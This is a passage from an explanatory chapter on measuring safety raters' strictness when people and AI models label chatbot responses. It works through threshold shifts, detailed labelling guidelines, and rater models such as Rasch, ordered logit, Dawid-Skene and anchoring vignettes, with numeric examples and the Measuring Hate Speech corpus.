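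More labels can separate these. If other raters label the same response, we can see whether the first rater's label was unusual. If the first rater labels more of the responses that others labeled, we can see whether they are generally strict. Asking them the same question again shows how much their own answers vary. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) uses repetition to study how changing a concept's definition changes AI models' labels. It measures a "repeat floor", the share of Claude Sonnet 5's labels that change when the model gets the same prompt and texts again. Only changes beyond that floor are evidence that the definition made a difference.

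A graded scale also extracts more from each judgment. A five-point scale gives each rater four cut-offs instead of one threshold, and rater $r$ gives a score above $k$ exactly when

$$u(x) > t_{r,k}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

We can now see part of a rater's order from scores alone, including differences between responses that the rater would put on the same side of the line for "unsafe". But raters place the four cut-offs differently. Suppose the robbery answers have severities of 0, 2, 3 and 5. Ruth's cut-offs are at 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4, and Karl's are at 1, 2.5, 4 and 6.

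| Answer | Severity | Ruth's score | Ruth's label | Karl's score | Karl's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | safe | 1 | safe |
| B | 2 | 3 | unsafe | 2 | safe |
| C | 3 | 4 | unsafe | 3 | safe |
| D | 5 | 5 | unsafe | 4 | unsafe |

Ruth considers an answer unsafe starting at a score of 3, but Karl gives a 3 to an answer he considers safe, so no single cut-off score reproduces both raters' labels. Subtracting each rater's average doesn't make their scores match either, because the two raters give A the same score but differ by one point on the other answers. A developer who wants to know where each rater draws the line should therefore ask for a safe/unsafe label as well as a score.

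Some raters also use the ends of a scale more often than others do. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), a study of bias in news text, people who were more confident in their ratings gave more extreme ones, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.45 across the four types of bias. A 5 from a confident rater and a 4 from a hesitant one might therefore reflect the same view of the text.

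### When harmful items become rare

So far we have assumed that each rater's threshold is fixed. Levari and colleagues showed that people can widen a category as examples of it become rare, an effect they call prevalence-induced concept change.

In the first experiment, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The effect persisted in later experiments when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

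In the experiment closest to safety rating, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals each. The researchers had used the earlier ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that supposedly relieved itching but actually caused it. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share was a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72, or roughly three proposals.

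The students who saw fewer unethical proposals were more likely to reject ambiguous ones in their last 48 decisions than in their first 48, while the other students showed no such increase. This looks like a change in threshold, since the shift was concentrated on ambiguous proposals and students still rejected the worst proposals most often.

If safety raters behave the same way, developers could underestimate their own progress. If training made a chatbot's harmful responses much rarer, raters might begin to flag borderline responses that they used to pass, so the measured rate of unsafe responses would fall by less than it would have under the original threshold. Two raters who started with the same threshold could also end up with different ones if one labelled ordinary conversations and the other labelled deliberate attempts to get harmful answers.

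One explanation is range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the mildest and most extreme items they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. We can write a simple version as

$$J = wR + (1-w)Q$$

where $R$ is the item's position in the range, from 0 to 1, $Q$ is the share of the other items that are milder, and $w$ is the weight on the range.

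Suppose a response has a severity of 5 in a batch of ten whose severities run from 0 to 10, and five of the other nine are milder. With $w$ at one half, $J$ is 0.53. If harmful responses become rare and eight of the other nine are milder, $J$ rises to 0.69, so a rater who flags anything above 0.6 would now flag this response. But if the one worse response had a severity of 20 instead of 10, $R$ would fall to 0.25 and $J$ to 0.57, and the rater would no longer flag it. Levari tested this idea in 2022. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that widening the range of the rare category reduced or removed the effect.

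Another explanation looks at one judgment after the next. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, describe a model by Robert Wilson in which the chance of a "yes" on trial $t$ is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_f f_t + \beta_F F_t + \beta_C C_t\big)$$

Here $f_t$ is the strength of the current item, $F_t$ is a weighted sum of recent items and $C_t$ is a weighted sum of the person's recent answers. The last two terms in effect move the threshold from one item to the next. A run of weak items makes the current item seem stronger by comparison, while a run of "no" answers makes another "no" more likely. On this account a rater's threshold moves slightly even when the mix of items stays the same. (The order of questions can also affect AI raters, as studies of hate speech rating have found.)

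Later studies partly support the original findings:

- Devine and colleagues repeated the colour and ethics experiments with 60 younger and 60 older adults. In the condition where blue dots became rarer, the share of younger adults who called a dot that was 33% blue "blue" rose from 19% to 73%, compared with a rise from 30% to 58% among older adults. The ethics effect was statistically significant only in the younger group.
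- Lyu and colleagues found the effect for colours when people got no feedback, but it reversed when they did. People who learned after each dot whether they were right became less willing to call dots blue as blue dots grew rare. Raters who regularly get corrected against reference labels might therefore become more lenient.
- Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, tested an extension to judgments of women's bodies. The original study of 419 women had found that they judged more bodies overweight as thin bodies became common. The replication, with 201 women, found no significant effect. The replicators thought the design was probably to blame, because it included few images in the range where judgments were most likely to shift.

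Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal. They note that it seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that social expectations matter too. They also trained a small neural network on changing mixes of two categories, and it became biased towards the common category instead of the rare one. The network was far simpler than the language models that rate chatbot responses, so we can't infer from this result how those models would behave.

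The mix of items may affect how people perceive them as well as where they draw the line. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found that the mix of colours changed people's judgments of how similar the colours were, even when the task did not involve sorting them into categories.

The ethics experiment also had the weakest effect in the original study. Devine and colleagues suggest that one reason could be the time between judgments, which was about five seconds for the proposals and less than one second for the dots. Safety raters may spend much longer on each response, so the effect on them could be weaker. A developer can check for a shift by mixing a few anchor items of similar severity into each batch. If a rater starts flagging anchor items similar to those they used to pass, their threshold has probably moved.

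### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Instructions can also move thresholds, and developers sometimes write them for that purpose. Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished two approaches in 2022. Under the descriptive approach, the developer asks for the raters' own views, so differences in thresholds and in the order of harms are part of what the labels should record. Under the prescriptive approach, raters apply one view specified in the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. Disagreement then means that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines don't settle the case.

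If five raters have thresholds from 1 to 5, a developer taking the descriptive approach would find the spread useful because it shows how opinion is distributed. A developer taking the prescriptive approach would want all five to use the same threshold. A short instruction such as "mark harmful responses unsafe" doesn't tell raters which approach to follow. Some will give their own opinion and others will guess what the developer wants, and no one can tell from the labels who did which.

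A prescriptive definition can be very long. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (May 2026), Berlin and Swanda of Cisco wrote what they call a constitution for each category of harm. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and it includes exclusions, worked examples and rulings on difficult cases.

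Human annotators and three AI models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) received the same constitutions. Each rater judged whether the user in a conversation was trying to cause or obtain harm. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get the same label from all three people, or from all three models.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
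| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The test set had only 392 conversations, so the gap for harassment is about two conversations. The gap for nonviolent crime is about 118 conversations against 33, but many of the disputed cases may have been alike. In about 100 cases similar to a request for a free copy of a copyrighted film, only one of four annotators flagged the request, although the constitution lists piracy as a crime. Berlin and Swanda think the other three followed their intuition that piracy isn't really a crime.

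If three raters order responses the same way, they disagree on those that fall between their lowest and highest thresholds, and on no others. But votes can also split because raters order responses differently or misunderstand something. For example, only two of the four annotators labelled a request for an insulting note to a Jewish classmate as harassment. The other two probably thought it belonged under hate speech, although the task allowed both labels, so they may have considered it just as harmful.

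### Do detailed rules align thresholds or orderings?

The comparison between people and models can't show how much a detailed definition helps people, because the annotators never worked from a short one. Berlin and Swanda tested both kinds of definition on models, using real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 0.4 per 1,000 with the constitution. These rates are low partly because harassment is rare, at about 9 conversations per 1,000 in the traffic used to weight the results, but the improvement is still large.

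Much of it came from exclusions. Under the constitution, for instance, raters should not flag hostility towards an AI or abuse in fiction without a real target. A rule like this does more than raise a threshold. Suppose one rater flags a violent fictional insult but passes a mild insult to a real person, and another does the reverse. Telling both to disregard the fictional insult resolves this crossing pair, but moving a threshold would not. In the terms used by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, the rule changes how much weight raters give to a feature of the response.

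The revisions to the harassment constitution support the same conclusion. An early version excluded political criticism of public figures. Models following it missed 65% of the test conversations that human annotators had called harassment, and flagged 1.7% of the rest. After a series of narrow changes, the miss rate fell to 48% and the false-alarm rate to 1.2%. Lowering the threshold alone could not have reduced false alarms, so the revisions must have changed which conversations ranked as worse.

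The first version also shows that labels can be consistent without matching anyone's judgment. The models missed 26 conversations, 23 of which all four annotators had labelled as harassment. Many were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. Models could agree perfectly with one another while applying a rule that excludes such requests.

Detailed rules seem to do less to align thresholds. Each constitution has a "conservatism" setting for how readily raters should flag when they are unsure. At the highest setting, raters should "only flag when all required elements are unambiguously present." But they can disagree about what counts as unambiguous. The three leading models still disagreed 191 times under the constitutions, and most of the cases in a sample that was checked were genuinely ambiguous. Each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a person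 could settle the matter only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Berlin and Swanda conclude that the setting doesn't give raters a shared starting point.

That is partly a disagreement about evidence, since two raters may agree on how harmful harassment is but require different amounts of proof that it is happening. The study of definitions in social science gives its models a third label, "indeterminate", for texts that lack the information a definition requires. A label like this could keep a rater who lacks information from appearing lenient, although raters would still have to agree on when to use it.

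A true threshold difference can be hard to recognise. In Berlin and Swanda's study, the smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, was the one that flagged the conversation in 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6. We would expect this pattern from a strict rater with nearly the same order of harms as Opus. But Berlin and Swanda found that Nano was matching harmful keywords and ignoring the exclusions that followed. It treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. Asking it to be more lenient might reduce these errors, but it could also make it miss real harassment.

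Models may respond more to definitions than people do. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, changing the definition moved the gender bias ratings of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far as people's. This fits Berlin and Swanda's view that people fall back on intuition when a definition is long. But *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) warns that models learn strong default meanings for common concepts during training, which can conflict with the definition they are given.

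A more direct test would have raters compare pairs of responses and label each response, before and after reading the detailed rules. If the rules align the raters' orderings, their comparisons should become more alike and crossing pairs should become rarer. If the rules align their thresholds, their labels on shared responses should converge even where their comparisons already agreed.

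## Estimating a threshold for each rater

Researchers have to infer a rater's threshold from the rater's labels, which also depend on how harmful the responses are and on accidental errors. Exam marks similarly depend on both the quality of the work and the harshness of the examiner. Specialists in educational testing developed statistical models to separate the two, and researchers now apply those models to people and AI systems that rate AI responses.

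### A threshold from five anchor items

We can start from the model that allows for slips, in which rater $r$ flags response $x$ with probability

$$P(r \text{ flags } x) = \sigma\big(u(x) - t_r\big), \qquad \log\frac{P(r \text{ flags } x)}{P(r \text{ passes } x)} = u(x) - t_r$$

The two equations are equivalent. The threshold $t_r$ is now the harm severity at which the rater is equally likely to say "safe" and "unsafe". Severity is measured in logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of a flag by about 2.7.

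Suppose five anchor items have known severities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a rater flags three of them. The best estimate of the threshold is the value that makes the rater's labels as probable as possible. A little calculus shows that, at this value, the expected number of flags equals the actual number:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \sigma(u_i - t_r) = 3$$

We can find the threshold by trial and error. The table shows the chance of a flag for each anchor.

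| Trial threshold | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 2.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 3.33 |
| −0.59 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 3.00 |

So the estimate is −0.59. Because the anchors are symmetric around zero, a rater who flags two of them has an estimated threshold of +0.59. The two thresholds differ by 1.18 logits, so the stricter rater's odds of flagging any given response are about 3.3 times the other's. For the anchor at 0, the stricter rater has a 64% chance of flagging it and the other rater has a 36% chance.

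Five labels are far too few to establish this difference. An item that the rater flags with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ to the precision of the estimate, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the sum of these contributions. The standard error here is about 1.1, nearly twice the size of the estimate. Reducing it to 0.3 would take about 67 anchors with the same spread.

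The estimate also depends only on how many anchors the rater flags, not on which ones. A rater who flags the three mildest anchors and passes the two worst also gets −0.59, even though those labels are about 400 times less probable under the model than flags on only the three worst.

Analysts therefore check how well each rater fits the model. A common statistic, the mean-square, takes the squared gap between each label (1 or 0) and its predicted probability $p$, divides it by $p(1-p)$, and averages the results. It should be around 1 if the model is right. It is 0.35 for the rater who flags the three worst anchors and 4.9 for the one who flags the three mildest.

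### Raters who flag everything

A rater who flags all five anchors has no finite threshold estimate. The probability of five flags is 0.60 if the threshold is −3, 0.93 if it is −5 and 0.9995 if it is −10, so a lower threshold always fits better. The labels are evidence that the rater's threshold is below most of the anchors, but not of how far below. For a rater who flags nothing, a higher threshold always fits better, so there is no finite estimate either.

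Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists several remedies, including treating the score as slightly less extreme than it was. If we count five flags as 4.5, the estimated threshold is −2.90. Winsteps usually subtracts 0.3 instead (*EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*), which would give −3.51. Wright's justification is that testers choose items they consider relevant, so an extreme score probably means the true value is only just outside the range of the test.

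Another remedy is to assume a distribution for the raters' thresholds, known as a prior. If it is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the rater flags $k$ anchors, the condition for the best estimate becomes

$$\sum_i \sigma(u_i - t_r) = k + \frac{t_r - m}{s^2}$$

With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, every rater gets a finite estimate:

| Anchors flagged | Estimate without a prior | Estimate with a prior |
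|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | −1.38 |
| 4 | −1.93 | −0.82 |
| 3 | −0.59 | −0.27 |

The prior pulls every estimate toward the mean, but the pull weakens as labels accumulate. A rater who flagged 60 of 100 anchors with the same spread would have an estimate of −0.56.

Partial pooling estimates the mean and standard deviation from all the raters' labels, so we don't have to guess them. Each rater's estimated threshold then depends on their own labels and, to a lesser extent, on everyone else's. This works well when most raters have labelled only a few responses, but it makes an unusual rater with few labels look more typical than they are. If a small minority of raters is much stricter than the rest, a developer needs plenty of labels from them, or pooling could hide the difference.

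### Several cutpoints on a graded scale

We can add slips in the same way to a rater's four cut-offs on a five-point scale, which statisticians call cutpoints:

$$P(r \text{ scores } x \text{ above } k) = \sigma\big(u(x) - t_{r,k}\big), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

The chance of a particular score is the difference between two of these probabilities. For example, the chance of a 3 is the chance of scoring above 2 minus the chance of scoring above 3. This model is called ordered logit. Ordered probit replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape.

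Earlier we gave answer C a severity of 3, with Ruth's cutpoints at 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4 and Karl's at 1, 2.5, 4 and 6. Adding slips gives these chances for each score:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 12% | 6% | 20% | 35% | 27% |
| Karl | 12% | 26% | 35% | 22% | 5% |

Ruth will most likely give C a 4 and Karl a 3, as they did without slips, but either could give any score. We can therefore learn little about a rater's cutpoints from a single score.

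*Skewed Score* (2025) uses an ordered logit model to study AI graders. The distances between the estimated cutpoints show whether the steps between scores are equal. If two cutpoints are far apart, the score between them covers a wide range of responses.

The graded response model, from educational testing, adds a number $a_r$ for how sharply a rater's scores respond to harm severity:

$$P(r \text{ scores } x \text{ above } k) = \sigma\big(a_r\,(u(x) - t_{r,k})\big)$$

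This number is called discrimination. A rater with high discrimination switches quickly from low scores to high ones as severity passes a cutpoint. A rater with discrimination near zero gives scores that barely depend on severity, so their cutpoints mean very little.

Some papers write the formula in a way that makes thresholds easy to misread. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people mark each of 3,000 Italian social media comments on immigration as racist or not. They fitted

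$$P(r \text{ flags } x) = \Phi\big(\lambda_r\, u(x) - \gamma_r\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\lambda_r$ is discrimination and $u(x)$ is how racist the comment is. They call $\gamma_r$ the threshold, but the rater reaches a 50% chance of flagging at $\gamma_r/\lambda_r$. Annotator 5 has a slightly higher $\gamma$ than annotator 4 (1.41 against 1.39) but also a higher $\lambda$ (2.25 against 2.00). Annotator 5's 50% point is therefore lower, at 0.63 against 0.70. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it shows that comparing $\gamma$ alone can put raters in the wrong order of strictness.

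### The many-facet Rasch model

The most widely used model of this family for raters comes from exam marking. It extends a model by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, which placed the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, added the examiner. For harm ratings we can write their formula as

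$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = u(x) - d_i - t_r - f_k$$

The left side is the log odds that the rater gives a score of $k$ instead of the next score down. The terms on the right are the "facets":

- $u(x)$ is the harm severity of the response.
- $d_i$ belongs to question $i$, if raters answer several questions about each response. "Does it call for violence?" should have a higher value than "Is it disrespectful?", because raters say yes to it only for worse responses.
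- $t_r$ is the rater's overall threshold.
- $f_k$ is the height of the step from score $k-1$ to score $k$, which is the same for every rater.

With one yes/no question, $d_i$ and $f_k$ drop out, leaving the earlier $u(x) - t_r$. In a second version, Linacre and colleagues replace $f_k$ with $f_{r,k}$, so each rater has their own steps as well as their own overall level.

These steps differ slightly from the cutpoints of the graded response model. A step is the point where two neighbouring scores are equally likely, so if raters rarely use one of the scores, the estimated steps can come out in the wrong order. This suggests that the scale has more levels than raters can use. The Rasch model assumes equal discrimination for all raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) relaxes this assumption.

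Linacre and colleagues tried the model on a certification exam for laboratory technicians, in which 15 trained judges marked 287 candidates on a scale from 0 to 3. The judges' terms ran from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, a wider spread than chance would explain. Under the model, a candidate who got 25 points from harsh judges had the same estimated ability as another who got 33. If the pass mark had been 30 points, only the second would have passed.

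Giving each judge their own steps, instead of a shared set, changed the estimates and raised the harshest judge's term from 0.51 to 0.90. Because rater estimates depend on this choice, a developer should check that any conclusion about a rater holds under both versions of the model.

### What "severity" means in this literature

Papers on Rasch models call the rater's term "severity". *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a Rasch model to summaries. As in exam marking, a high score is good and a rater with high "severity" is strict.

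With harm ratings, a high score is bad, so the meaning of "severity" flips. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the same formula for hate speech, but a rater with high "severity" there is less likely to call a comment hateful, and so is lenient about harm. By contrast, *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) interprets a rater's severity as sensitivity to harm, which suggests that a high value means more flags. The surest way to interpret such a result is to check whether the rater with the highest value flags a lot or a little.

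### Fitting the model to ratings of AI output

Kartáč and colleagues built a method for checking AI answers to veterinary questions. Veterinary students and practitioners scored 4,068 claims from such answers on a scale of 1 to 5 for how much harm could follow if the claim was wrong and a vet acted on it. Three people scored each claim. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.467 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for several raters and ordered scores.

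Kartáč and colleagues then fitted a Rasch model with separate cutpoints for each annotator. The cutpoints differed substantially, but every annotator's mean-square fit statistic was close to 1. They concluded that the annotators scored consistently but used the scale differently. They averaged the cutpoints to create a composite annotator, and used its expected score for each claim as the final score.

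The mean-squares are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because the model estimates the spread of harm among the claims from the same scores. If all the annotators ordered the claims somewhat differently, the estimated values would be closer together, the model would predict noisier scores, and the mean-squares could still be close to 1. They are good for finding one annotator who differs from the others, but they can't rule out that all the annotators differ from one another. Repeated scores from the same people, or direct comparisons, would be a better test of a shared order.

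*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) estimates separate cutpoints for each rater in older data from OpenAI, in which 15 people scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Some raters were consistently strict or lenient. Rater 10's cutpoints were widely spaced for many of the systems that wrote the summaries, meaning that this rater mostly used the middle of the scale.

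On raw averages, the best AI system was T5, an older model trained on example summaries. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Strict raters, including Rater 10, had scored one of these two systems.

### What the data must contain

Absolute labels, like comparisons, don't fix the origin of the scale, because adding 5 to every severity and every threshold leaves the predicted labels unchanged. The analyst has to choose a zero, for instance by setting the average severity to 0. In the simple model, noise sets the unit, because one logit always multiplies the odds by the same factor. Once raters can differ in discrimination, doubling all the severities and thresholds and halving every $a_r$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a unit too. Cucco and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the variance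 to 1. Models with several dimensions can also be rotated, as *A Bias-Corrected Two-Stage Approach for Joint Modelling of Multidimensional Longitudinal HRQoL* (2026) notes for quality-of-life questionnaires.

Thresholds from separately fitted models therefore can't be compared unless something links the models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits people and AI models separately, so its rater terms can show which people are strict compared with other people, but not whether the AI models are stricter than people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system because they could not estimate one model covering all the systems. Their new ranking assumes that the separate scales have the same zero, so it should be read with some caution.

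Items shared between groups let us tell a stricter group of raters from a more harmful batch. Without them, we could add 2 to every severity in one group's batch and to every threshold in that group and fit the labels just as well. Linacre and colleagues warn about the same problem when one judge marks everyone on the first exam task and another judge marks everyone on the second.

Two raters don't have to share items if other raters link them. In the technicians' exam, one judge marked each performance, but three judges marked each candidate and the combinations varied between candidates, which connected all 15 judges. Indirect links are less precise. If the difference between raters 1 and 2 has a standard error of 0.3, and so does the difference between raters 2 and 3, the difference between raters 1 and 3 has a standard error of about 0.42 when the errors are independent.

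Anchor items can also link new raters to an existing scale. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the scores of hate speech comments fixed at values estimated from people's ratings, then estimated where AI raters fell on that scale.

Finally, each rater has to label enough responses near their own threshold. Labelling a response exactly at the threshold gives about fourteen times as much information about where the threshold is as labelling one four logits away. Since nobody knows the threshold in advance, a developer can start with widely spread anchors and then choose more near the first estimate. Computerised exams choose questions in a similar way.

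### Combining comparisons and labels

So far we have treated the anchors' severities as known, but comparison labels can help us estimate them. Suppose many raters compare the robbery answers, and 88% say that B is more harmful than A, 73% that C is more harmful than B, and 88% that D is more harmful than C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to gaps of 2, 1 and 2 logits. If we set A at 0, the four answers are at 0, 2, 3 and 5.

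The absolute labels then give an estimate of each rater's threshold. Ruth flags three of the four answers, which gives a threshold of 0.73. Karl flags one, which gives 4.27. Inge also flags one, so she gets the same estimate as Karl, although her labels fit the shared order badly. With only four labels per rater, even the gap between Ruth and Karl is less than twice its standard error.

We don't need to do this in two stages. A single model can fit both kinds of data by maximising

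$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(u(x_i) - u(y_i)\big) \;+ \sum_{\text{labels}} \log \sigma\big(s_{r,x}\,(u(x) - t_r)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the response that the rater found more harmful in comparison $i$, and $s_{r,x}$ is $+1$ if rater $r$ flagged $x$ and $-1$ if not. The comparisons affect only the severities. The labels determine the thresholds and add some information about the severities.

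The *BeaverTails* cost model has the same two parts but sets every rater's threshold to zero. Giving each rater a separate threshold would add only one number per rater, but the developer would have to record who gave each label.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) develops a model of this kind in which all raters share one threshold, learned from the data. In simulations with a fixed budget, collecting both labels and comparisons worked better than collecting either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and an algorithm chose which of them to compare. For safety, this would favour quick labels for most responses and comparisons among the most harmful ones.

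The formula above assumes that comparisons and labels are equally noisy. They may not be, since a rater might find it easier to compare two responses than to judge one alone. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) cites earlier evidence that one set of values can fit both formats well if the model allows a different amount of noise in each. We can do this by multiplying $u(x) - t_r$ by a number $a$, which is below 1 if labels are noisier than comparisons. Without $a$, the model may place the thresholds too close together or too far apart.

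*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons and scores to rank chatbots judged by AI models. Its scoring model includes a strictness term for each AI judge, and its comparison model corrects for biases such as favouring longer answers or answers from the judge's own model family. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so the correction changed the order of a fair number of pairs. The paper reports MT-Bench estimates for position, length and family effects, but not for the judges' strictness.

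Graded comparisons cannot replace absolute labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on raters' judgments of how much better one response is than another. A cutpoint in such data separates "slightly better" from "much better", so it applies to the gap between two responses, not to how harmful either one is.

Comparisons within a prompt leave a separate unknown constant for each prompt, and labels can help with this too. If Ruth labels answers about robbery and answers about medication, her threshold puts both sets on the same scale, provided she applies the same threshold to both topics. If she is stricter about medical advice, the model will place all the medical answers too high, unless some raters also compare answers across the two prompts.

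### Dawid and Skene: strictness as error

A. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a different model in 1979, and it remains popular for combining crowdworkers' labels. It assumes that every response is truly safe or truly unsafe and that raters sometimes label it wrongly. Each rater has a sensitivity, the chance of flagging a truly unsafe response, and a specificity, the chance of passing a truly safe one.

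The procedure usually starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and works out each rater's sensitivity and specificity from it. It then uses these to update the odds that each response is unsafe:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_{r \text{ flags}} \frac{\text{sens}_r}{1-\text{spec}_r} \prod_{r \text{ passes}} \frac{1-\text{sens}_r}{\text{spec}_r}$$

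where $\pi$ is the overall share of unsafe responses. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

Take strict rater A and lenient rater B from the ten-response example, and add a rater M whose threshold lies between theirs. The majority vote matches M's labels, so starting from it gives these results, which further steps do not change:

| Rater | Flags | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
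| A | 4 to 10 | 100% | 60% |
| M | 6 to 10 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 8 to 10 | 60% | 100% |

M appears perfect, A appears to raise false alarms, and B appears to miss harms, yet all three rank the responses in the same order. If two more raters with A's threshold joined the panel, the majority would flag responses 4 to 10. M would then appear to miss two of the seven unsafe responses, even though only the majority's threshold had changed and M's judgment had not.

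The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent once we know whether a response is truly safe. Threshold differences violate this assumption. A's two false alarms are on responses 4 and 5, the safe responses closest to the line. A second rater with the same threshold would flag the same two, so both raters would flag 40% of the safe responses. If their errors were independent, they would both flag only $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ on average. The model would therefore count the second flag as independent evidence and be too confident that the response is unsafe.

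Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, object that the model doesn't capture important features of real ratings. They add terms for each item, including its difficulty. The extended model can account for raters disagreeing more about borderline responses, but it still estimates one consensus label for each response.

Dawid and Skene's approach makes sense when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a response contains a working password. It can also suit prescriptive guidelines that settle nearly every case. When raters give their own views of what is unsafe, it treats differences in their standards as differences in competence.

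### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use a method called anchoring vignettes, which treats differences in cutpoints as differences in how people use words. Gary King and colleagues introduced it in 2004 to compare answers across countries. In their example, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the political influence of several fictional people, described in short vignettes. When they used those ratings to correct for how each person used the scale, the order of the two countries reversed.

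The simplest correction replaces a person's score with its position among that person's own vignette scores. Suppose Ruth and Karl both score robbery answers B and C as vignettes, then score answer D. Ruth gives B, C and D scores of 3, 4 and 5, and Karl gives them 2, 3 and 4. Both raters place D above both vignettes, so their corrected results agree. A more elaborate version fits an ordered probit model in which the vignettes help to estimate each person's cutpoints.

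The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for everything else. A safety rater who recognises the vignettes as a test might score them more carefully than the rest of the batch, or follow the written policy more closely. Mixing the vignettes into the batch unannounced reduces this risk.

The second assumption is that everyone perceives each vignette in the same way, apart from random error. Inge breaks it because she finds B worse than C. She differs from Ruth and Karl in what she considers harmful, not only in how she uses the numbers, so correcting her other scores by her answers to B and C would distort them. Her reversed order reveals the problem. If she kept the usual order but saw both vignettes as much more harmful than the others do, the problem would be hidden, and the correction would treat her view of the harm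 as a habit of giving high scores.

The same responses can serve as vignettes and anchor items, but the two have different aims. King and colleagues wanted to remove differences in cutpoints to compare what people were describing. A developer who does the same can place D above B and C on a common scale, but still needs the raters' safe/unsafe labels to learn that Ruth would block all three and Karl only D.

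## What fitted rater models show in hate speech data

Hate speech researchers built a large dataset specifically to fit a Rasch model to it, so it is good for checking whether one threshold per rater is enough to describe how people and AI models judge harmful text.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 people in the United States through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers first defined eight levels of speech about a group, from supportive remarks through bias, hostility and dehumanisation to threats of violence and calls for genocide. They then wrote ten questions to cover that range. Some ask whether a comment is disrespectful or insulting, others whether it calls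 for violence or mass killing, and one asks whether it is hate speech.

Each person rated 26 comments. Six were anchor items from a small reference set with examples of different levels. About four people rated each of the other 20. Overlapping batches linked all the raters, and everyone saw both mild and extreme comments.

The Rasch model explains each answer by the comment's score, the question's position on the same scale and the rater's threshold. If one rater rates comments as more hateful than other people who saw the same comments, the fit lowers that rater's threshold. If most of a comment's raters rate it as more hateful than they usually rate comments, the fit raises the comment's score.

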